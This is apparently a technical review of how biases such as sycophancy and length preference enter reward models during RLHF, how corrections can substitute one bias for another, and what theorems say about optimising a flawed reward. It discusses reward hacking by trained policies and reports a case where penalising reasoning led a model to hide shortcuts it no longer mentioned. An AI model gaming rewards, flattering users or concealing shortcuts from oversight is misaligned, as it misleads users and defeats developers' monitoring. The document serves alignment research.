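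This result seems to contradict the Llama comparison, in which the pretrained model lacked the biases. One of Itzhak's measures shows how both can be right. It tests whether a model judges a valid argument differently when its conclusion is believable. The pretrained versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. After their original fine-tuning they scored −0.32 and +0.50, and most models kept their family's direction when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, but pretraining largely determined its direction. Comparing checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning would have revealed only the effect of fine-tuning. The swap involved no preference training, so it does not show how strongly a reward can change such a bias. Reward models also inherit leanings from pretraining, which gives pretraining a separate way to influence judgements.

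Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) included preference training in *Value Drifts*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and saved checkpoints throughout. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive when it trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset with mostly supportive answers.

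Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular datasets then changed little, though their figures are less clear. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the researchers attribute to supervised training on Alpaca.

The team attributes the small shifts to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed in style. This agrees with the covariance formula, which predicts little change in a feature that is unrelated to the reward. To test this, the team built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO shifted the models' positions strongly. PPO still left them almost unchanged, though weakening its KL penalty allowed larger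 shifts. A finding that preference training "does not change values" therefore applies to the particular dataset, method and penalty used.

Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and others, which reports that supervised fine-tuning drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

The evidence from open models on whether sycophancy comes from the reward signal is mixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines the training data of three model families, including OLMo 3, by measuring how far examples lie along a direction in the model's internal activity. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, supervised examples averaged +0.038 and preference data +0.066, while data from an earlier stage averaged −0.057. Supervised data leaned the same way as preference data, though less per example. This method can identify suspicious data, but retraining is needed to show how the data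 affected the model.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) did retrain. In the same OLMo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The DPO data contained two kinds of answer pairs. In some, a GPT model had judged which answer was better. In the others, the preferred and rejected answers came from two different models, and nobody judged them individually. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs reproduced less than half of the increase, while training on only the unjudged pairs produced more sycophancy than the full dataset had.

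The researchers then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models. The more sycophantic the source of the preferred answers was relative to the source of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Preference training amplified the bias without a biased rater or a separate reward model. An auditor who finds that a shift began during preference training should therefore check which models wrote the answers and who or what judged them.

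## Correcting a reward bias and checking the correction

A developer who knows where a bias came from can correct the preference data, change the reward, or train the policy less strongly against that reward. Each of these can remove the measured bias while making something else worse, so the developer also has to test the resulting policy.

### Relabelling and balancing the data

If raters preferred answers that agreed with false claims, the developer can have people check the facts and label those pairs again. This removes the error before it reaches the reward model, but it requires new labels and works only where someone can establish the right answer.

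Balancing the data needs no new labels. To remove a preference for long answers, a developer can discard pairs until long and short answers win equally often. This goes wrong if long answers won partly because they were better. Suppose every pair contains one long and one short answer, and 80% of the long answers are correct but only 50% of the short ones. Raters always choose a correct answer over a wrong one and otherwise choose at random, so the long answer wins 65% of the time. If the developer randomly discards pairs that the long answer won until each length wins half, the short answer wins 65% of the remaining pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn a preference for short answers that no rater had.

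Something similar may have happened to the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, which chose correct answers less often when those answers were verbose. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how developers had curated the training data by length.

Developers can also add artificial pairs to the training data. Lamparth and colleagues describe a method that pairs an answer to the prompt with one written for a different prompt, and labels the second answer the loser. A long, tidy answer then loses whenever it is off the subject. The method's guarantee depends on assumptions about what causes raters' choices. It works better for features such as length than for agreement with the user, which depends on the prompt.

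### Subtracting a feature from the reward

Lamparth and colleagues analyse corrections that act on a single feature of the reward. The auditor lists features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, confidence and agreement, and fits a linear regression of the reward on all of them. The data for this regression are the audit distribution, meaning the prompts and answers on which the auditor tests the reward model. The coefficient $g_i$ measures how much the reward rises with feature $i$ when the other listed features stay the same. The correction subtracts that contribution:

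$$M_i(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

If the reward rises by 0.4 points for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments), the operator $M_i$ subtracts 0.4 points for every 100. A new regression on the same data then gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the correction passes this test automatically. Length penalties, the agreement penalty and the linear correction of hidden states work similarly.

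The trained policy writes its own answers, and the features may be related differently in them. These answers and their prompts form the policy-induced distribution. Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward, using the same reference policy and $\beta$ for both. They classify the result by the change in average true reward and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changes.

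| True reward | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a smaller subtraction may work. It can also happen because the feature carried useful information, as length does when longer answers are more complete. In that case, a smaller subtraction does less damage but is still worse than making no correction.

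### Why audit scores cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited answer. They construct cases with identical audits but different outcomes.

Suppose the true reward is quality, but the reward model adds length, confidence and quality. In the audit data, the three features are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Subtracting length leaves confidence plus quality. The developer uses this corrected reward to train several reference policies, whose answers combine the features in different ways.

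If the features follow normal distributions, training moves the average of each one by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation between length and confidence in the reference policy's answers, and $\rho_q$ the correlation between length and quality. Rewarding length had been moving confidence by $\rho_c/\beta$ and quality by $\rho_q/\beta$, so removing that reward changes them by

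$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_c}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_q}{\beta}$$

The table adapts the example in the proof, with $\beta = 1$.

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
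| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the reference policy. The audit data, reward model, correction and true reward are the same in every row, so any score calculated from them is the same too, whether it measures ranking accuracy, win rate or correlation with the true reward. Collecting more audit data would not change this.

The proof assumes that the audit answers don't come from the reference policy. If they do, and the auditor knows $\beta$, the auditor can reweight them by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the covariance formula, and estimate both changes without training anything. As before, these estimates are unreliable under strong optimisation.

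Scores based only on rankings also don't detect changes in the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by four leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as dividing $\beta$ by four. For the model that wrongly agreed 30% of the time and got a half-point bonus for agreement, this raises the rate of wrong agreement after training from 41% to 76%. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the rewards, so a developer should report the spread before and after.

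A second theorem shows that an evaluator can identify the outcome from answers written by both trained policies, the true rewards of those answers, and a list of the unwanted features. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is mainly useful to developers as a guide to what to measure. It covers only the listed features, and only their averages, so a policy that became overconfident about history and equally underconfident about medicine would show no change.

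The correction can also depend on the audit data. In a simulation where the reward included the square of length, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average length of the audit answers. This reversed the sign of $g_i$ and changed the outcome from contaminated success to harmful substitution.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

To see whether substitution happens in practice, the same team trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each answer's reward for every 100 tokens, and did four training runs at each setting.

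| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts in the model's own words | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning, caused the damage.

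The proposed explanation is that expressions of doubt take up words and reward models favour confidence, so a model under pressure to be brief leaves them out. This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. It used only one small policy and one reward model.

Sycophancy did not change significantly, although its correlation with response length gave reason to expect a change. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault, and the responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. Such a correlation is a reason to measure both features, but it doesn't prove that penalising one will increase the other.

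### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled together. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school maths problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction.

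The effects on quality were mixed. Length-adjusted win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. The other correction, the linear one by Fein and colleagues, still improved results for four of the five reward models.

The team also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to show that its correction succeeded, though some of the corrections may well have worked. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in the retest. Another 12 reported an improvement in the trained policy's answers but did not track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward on the policy's answers.

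Google describes a related problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting only the shortcuts it discussed would have recorded a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

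### Combining several reward models

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, so errors specific to one model partly cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves how far this can help. Suppose a developer draws $n$ reward models independently from the same training process. As $n$ grows, the true reward of the policy trained on their average approaches a limit, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the models' errors average to zero, this limit is what training on the true reward would achieve. Averaging does not remove a bias that the models share, so in that case the limit is what training on the biased reward would achieve.

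The table shows both cases for the model that wrongly agrees 30% of the time before training, with $\beta = 0.25$. Each reward model's error in the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the last column, every reward model also adds half a point for agreement.

| Reward models averaged | Wrong agreement, independent errors only | Wrong agreement, with a shared bias |
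|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 67% |
| 4 | 33% | 72% |
| 16 | 31% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 30% | 76% |

Averaging four reward models removes more than half of the increase if their errors are independent. It makes the result worse if they share a bias, because a single model's errors had been cancelling that bias on some prompts.

In experiments, ensembles have only partly prevented reward hacking, in which a policy earns a higher reward without doing what its developer wanted. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that they reduced it but did not prevent several real cases. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgements of several evaluators at first got better at school maths problems, but late in training its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator.

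The models in an ensemble should therefore differ in ways that affect their biases. Reward models inherit biases from their base models, so using several base models should help more than retraining one with different random seeds. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes options that need less compute, such as adding several scoring heads or several small trained modules to one shared network. It cites a comparison in which the add-on modules worked better against reward hacking. Both options keep the same base model, so they probably leave its inherited biases in place.

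### Scoring against explicit rubrics

A rubric makes the parts of a reward visible. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, into 329 separately scored items. A language model scores each answer on every item in use, and the reward is the weighted sum

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

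where $s_k$ is the score on item $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. The team used 89 items that varied enough in its experiments. To set the weights, it asked Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS models to rank answers according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to each model's rankings.

Agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy, because the user may be right. For the sycophancy item, the grader therefore compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores how much the substance changes.

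The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's fitted weight for it was positive, which means its rankings rewarded behaviour it was instructed to avoid. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. In an ordinary reward model, Gemma's preference would have been hidden among billions of parameters, but here a developer could see it and change one number.

The researchers tested such a change by asking trained models to rate the same text twice, once after the user had said they liked it and once after the user had said they disliked it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. It also reduced the difference for arguments, although the training had used only poems and maths solutions.

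A more general safeguard is to constrain the signs of the weights, so that weights on desirable behaviours cannot be negative and weights on undesirable ones cannot be positive. The rankings still determine how much each item matters. Gaebler and colleagues got similar results when they constrained every item except two about political arguments.

A rubric can also keep a bias out of the reward if its items cannot represent that bias. The researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the trained models, while rubric-based rewards mostly did not, even without sign constraints. One rubric item measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but no item recorded which jobs it recommended to each.

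If a sign constraint prevents the weight on sycophancy from being positive, fitting may still reward sycophancy indirectly by giving more weight to a permitted item that often accompanies it, such as warmth. Behaviour that the rubric omits can also change unnoticed. If the grader mistakenly gives the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score, a heavy penalty can favour that answer.

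The study also applied fairly limited optimisation. It used each reward to choose the best answer from a fixed set and then trained the model to imitate the chosen answers. Under reinforcement learning, a policy could search for answers that exploit the grader. Gaebler and colleagues call this an open question.

### Refreshing the reward model on the policy's own answers

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. Refreshing the reward model means training it further on the current policy's answers, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi did over successive rounds of feedback.

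New labels are expensive, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose a method called SAVE that does without them:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and an added component predicts the average score for that prompt.
3. The method labels answers clearly above the prediction as good and those clearly below it as bad, and discards the rest.
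4. The reward model trains on these labels, then scores the answers again for the policy's next update.

SAVE raised average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Policies trained with the refreshed reward model had a win rate of 33.9% on Arena-Hard, up from 30.2%.

These results are of little use for judging bias, because the labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the model scores agreeing answers half a point too high, more of them will be above the average and count as good, so the update may strengthen the preference for them. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots. Correcting a bias requires new data labelled by a source that does not share it, such as people who have checked the facts.

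### Stopping optimisation early

A developer can also leave the reward as it is and optimise less, by training for fewer steps, raising $\beta$ or choosing from fewer answers in best-of-N selection. This limits the damage because, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues show, the effect of a reward error on an answer's weight grows exponentially with $1/\beta$.

Weaker optimisation also reduces the benefit of training. Keeping the 30% model's rate of wrong agreement below 35%, despite the half-point bonus for agreement, requires a $\beta$ of at least 2.2. At $\beta = 2.2$, training raises accuracy only from 50% to 61% on questions where a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one. At $\beta = 0.25$, accuracy would reach 98%, but the rate of wrong agreement would be 76%.

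The reward can keep rising during overoptimisation, so developers have to decide when to stop optimising by checking the policy's answers against an outside standard. These checks need to measure the bias as well as average quality, because the bias can grow while average quality is still improving.

### A test plan for a proposed correction

1. Before training, write down the feature to correct, the other unwanted features to track, the standard for quality and the smallest change that would matter. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
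2. Score edited pairs with the original and the corrected reward. Compare answers within each prompt, and report how the spread of rewards has changed.
3. Sample unedited answers from the reference policy and use reweighting or best-of-N selection to predict the effect of each reward. In the tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, estimates of the gain in reward usually settled with fewer than a thousand answers per prompt, though a small $\beta$ needed more. Reject corrections that already fail here.
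4. Train policies on both rewards with the same settings and several random seeds. Repeat this with a reference policy from a different model family, since the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another.
5. Give the trained policies new prompts and measure the target feature, the other features and quality. Use known answers or human labels for quality, not the reward model.
6. If quality falls, try a half and a quarter of the correction. If neither does better than the original reward, the feature was probably carrying useful information.
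7. Search the new policy's answers for unwanted features that were not on the list.
8. If the policy will act as a judge, have it score the anchor set. A correction for flattery could make an essay grader too harsh, for example.

Steps 5 and 6 need enough data to distinguish a change from noise. Suppose the original policy answers 56% of 1,000 factual questions correctly and the corrected policy answers 54% of another 1,000. The 95% margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 percentage points, so the result is compatible with either no harm or a fall of 6 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 questions for each policy. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty, so the plan uses several seeds.

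Tracking more features also produces more false alarms, as does testing a judge repeatedly. Lamparth and colleagues accept more false alarms to miss fewer substitutions. A developer can repeat the measurement on new prompts before rejecting a correction. Even if a correction passes every test, Lamparth and colleagues advise claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel", because an unmeasured feature may have changed.

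## What can be proved about training on a biased reward

A theorem can cover every prompt and answer, provided its assumptions hold, while a test plan covers only the prompts and features its writer chose. Most theorems about reward training show that with enough data the policy approaches the best one for the reward used in training. They do not show that this reward is right, and a systematic error in it usually carries over to the trained policy.

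### Stable training on the wrong target

A training method is algorithmically stable if replacing one item in the training data barely changes the outcome. The results of such a method on its training data are therefore a good guide to its results on new data. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply this idea to the last step of RLHF, in which the policy learns from $n$ prompts. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and that the policy has the ideal form for some set of weights.

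Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward over all possible prompts, minus the KL penalty. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_S$ the one that training on the $n$ prompts produces, then with high probability

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_S) = \tilde{O}\big(n^{-1/2}\big)$$

The tilde hides logarithmic factors. Ignoring those, four times as many prompts halve the limit on the shortfall.

The main condition is feature coverage. The training prompts must reveal almost every combination of features that matters, and whatever they miss must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. For instance, if the answers to the training prompts never differed in whether they agreed with the user, training could not determine the right weight for agreement.

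The proof needs about $n^2$ steps to reach the same rate with ordinary gradient ascent over the whole dataset, and $n^4$ with the stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time. With 1,000 prompts, $n^4$ is a trillion steps, so the result is of little use for deciding how long a real run should be. In the team's simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall did shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

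The theorem also assumes that training uses the true reward. If the reward instead adds half a point for agreeing with a false claim, and agreement is one of the features, the same proof applies with the biased reward as the target. For the model that wrongly agreed 30% of the time before training, with $\beta = 0.25$, the theorem guarantees convergence to a policy that wrongly agrees 76% of the time. More prompts make this outcome more certain. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that if the training data contains societal biases, stability implies that "these biases will be propagated to the deployed model".

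### Separating sampling error from reward error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give the reward model's error its own term. A developer estimates a policy's value by drawing $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts and averaging their learned rewards, minus the KL penalty. Call this estimate $\hat{J}$ and the policy's true value $J^*$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

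$$|\hat{J} - J^*| \;\le\; \underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{C\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell - \ell^{\tau}|}_{\text{clipping}}$$

- The sampling term comes from using a limited number of prompts and answers.
- In the reward shift term, $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. The factor $C$ grows as the trained policy's answers move away from that data.
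- The clipping term arises because developers often cap the log-ratio $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at plus or minus $\tau$, so that a few rare answers don't dominate the KL estimate. This changes the penalty slightly.

Only the sampling term shrinks as $n$ grows. The table simplifies that term to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and sets the reward shift term to 0.05, with no clipping.

| $n$ | Sampling term | Bias term | Total |
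|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 |

Increasing the number of prompts, $n$, from ten thousand to a million reduces the sampling term by 90% but the total by only 15%. The arithmetic is the same for a bound in which $n$ is the number of comparisons and the raters share a bias.

The factor $C$ is the square root of the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2$ over the reference policy's answers, if the reward model learned from those answers and the prompts stay the same. The guarantee is weakest where training has made a rare behaviour common. When training raises wrong agreement from 30% to 76% and changes nothing else, $C$ is 1.4, so with a root-mean-square reward error of 0.05 the measured and true values can be up to 0.07 apart. When training raises wrong agreement from 1% to 60%, $C$ is 6.0, and the same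 reward error allows a gap of up to 0.30.

Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. This could help a developer decide whether to collect comparisons on new prompts or on the policy's newer answers. But $L$ is usually unobservable, because it measures distance from the true reward and preference labels record only what raters chose.

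### Comparisons do not identify the true reward

Even unlimited comparisons can leave the reward undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions cannot be distinguished using several common kinds of data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether a constant has been added to the reward of every answer to a prompt.

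Other ambiguities do change the policy. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with only two annotators and two answers, no method can always recover the annotators' average reward, even from unlimited data. Suppose each annotator makes half of the choices, answer A wins 60% of the time, and the dataset doesn't record who chose. Both of these cases fit:

| | First annotator chooses A | Second annotator chooses A | Average reward gap |
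|---|---|---|---|
| Similar tastes | 60% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Opposed tastes | 99.9% | 20.1% | 2.76 |

If $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives each answer half the time, training on the true average would produce answer A 60% of the time in one case and 94% in the other. Recording who made each choice and asking the same people repeatedly would distinguish the two cases.

A bias that all raters share is harder to detect. If 60% of choices favour an answer that agrees with the user, that answer may be better by 0.41 points, or the two answers may be equally good and the raters biased by 0.41 points. Both explanations predict the same choices from every rater, so even individual records would not help. Telling them apart requires information from outside the comparisons, such as a fact check.

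*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that when a reward is inferred from demonstrations, where a person shows the desired behaviour, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can produce a large error in the reward. If the person's behaviour meets a condition called log-concavity, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. The paper warns that anyone who relies on this limit when the condition fails could get a very bad reward without knowing it.

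### Feedback that is biased on some prompts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how many comparisons a learner needs when feedback is biased on only a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts. The proof imagines two possible worlds that differ in which answers are best on those prompts. On them, raters lean one way by $\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ they split 60–40. On all other prompts their choices carry no information. Let $\gamma$ be the average loss from using the policy that suits the wrong world. Any method that makes at most $n$ comparisons has, in at least one of the worlds, an expected loss of at least

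$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

Rare and slight biases take the most comparisons to resolve. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and a 51–49 split, the bound is still $0.11\gamma$ after 100,000 comparisons, but it is below $0.0001\gamma$ after a million. The theorem describes how many comparisons are needed, not a permanent gap, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

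The converse theorem gives the learner a reliable flag for the affected prompts. The learner can then collect comparisons only on those prompts and take a majority vote. To reduce the expected loss to $\eta$, it needs to look through at most about

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

prompts. With $\alpha = 5\%$, a 60–40 split and a target of one-tenth of $\gamma$, that means looking through about 2,300 prompts and collecting comparisons on the 115 or so that the flag marks. If the flag catches only a fraction of the affected prompts, the number to look through rises in inverse proportion.

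The paper's definition of the two worlds has a problem. Raters favour the better answer 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second, but which answer is better also changes between the worlds. If agreeing with the user is better in the first and correcting the user is better in the second, raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in both. No number of comparisons could then show which world is real, and a flag wouldn't help.

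The proofs avoid this by assuming that raters' choices differ between the worlds. For a real bias, a flag therefore restores learning only if the auditor also knows which way the raters lean or has correct labels for some of the flagged prompts. An auditor who knows that raters favour the wrong answer on flagged prompts can reverse the majority vote.

### Accurate reward models and poor policies

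A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a poor policy, even when raters have no bias. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, measured in the directions that the data covers. The paper also constructs cases where always picking the answer with the highest fitted reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less true reward than the best policy, however large $n$ is.

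For example, suppose one poor answer appears in only one comparison, however large the dataset is, and wins it by luck. The fitted reward model gives it a high reward, and the policy chooses it. The average error stays small because nearly all comparisons involve other answers. Zhu and colleagues restore the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate with a pessimistic method, which lowers the estimated reward of answers that the data covers poorly. The method still requires the data to cover the good answers.

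For a given reward model, there is also a limit that no method of choosing answers can beat. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. They measure coverage by $C^*$, the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the answers of a good policy $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in 16, $C^*$ is 16. For $C^*$ of at least 16, every method has a worst case in which it falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least

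$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^*\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With a root-mean-square error of 0.05 and $C^* = 16$, the shortfall is at least 0.05. The error can be this harmful because it may be concentrated in rare answers. If it all falls on a sixteenth of the answers, the reward for each of those is off by 0.2.

Generating more answers does not overcome this limit. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection eventually gets worse as $N$ grows, and in their tests on school maths problems its accuracy rose and then fell. They also designed a pessimistic method that matches the limit up to a constant factor and does not get worse with more answers, but the reward error still causes a shortfall.

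*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. Benchmark accuracy does not measure this variance, and a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy more slowly than one that ranks most pairs wrongly. The same reward model can also give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's. The proofs for these comparisons use a simplified policy, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

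If a bias correction reduces the variance of the reward, the policy will change less in a fixed number of steps, and it may look less biased only because it has learned less. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence, as well as after the same number of steps, would help detect this.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation in practice between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two possible outputs. The reward looks predictive in the training data, but optimising it lowers the rate at which people accept the output. According to Liu and colleagues, one of the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF is determining the conditions under which optimising a learned reward stays safe.

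### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that there are then policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such policies may be no better than the reference policy.

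The proof uses a policy that gives answers with very large errors slightly more often than the reference policy does. It gives answers with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises the average reward by one to two points in each row of the table. The reference policy gives such answers with probability $1/t^2$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

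| Size of error, $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

If the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, the policy can get the extra reward with almost no penalty by writing one extremely overrated answer in a thousand, but the penalty does not go away if the tail is light.

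The team also proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker. Ordinary biases are not independent of quality. For example, a bonus for agreeing with false claims goes to answers that are worse because they agree. Since the bonus is bounded, it cannot cause the catastrophic failure, but it can still make agreement with false claims much more common.

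Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for such a large divergence. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, though sampling provides little evidence about the rarest answers, and other reward models may differ. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that a bad policy with a high score exists, and whether training finds it depends on the algorithm.

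### Near-duplicate answers

The stability result of Li and colleagues covers training the policy but not fitting the reward model. In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of one candidate does not change the result. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this idea to reward models. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer changes every fitted reward by an arbitrarily small amount, provided the new answer is close enough to an existing one. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with the usual penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense.

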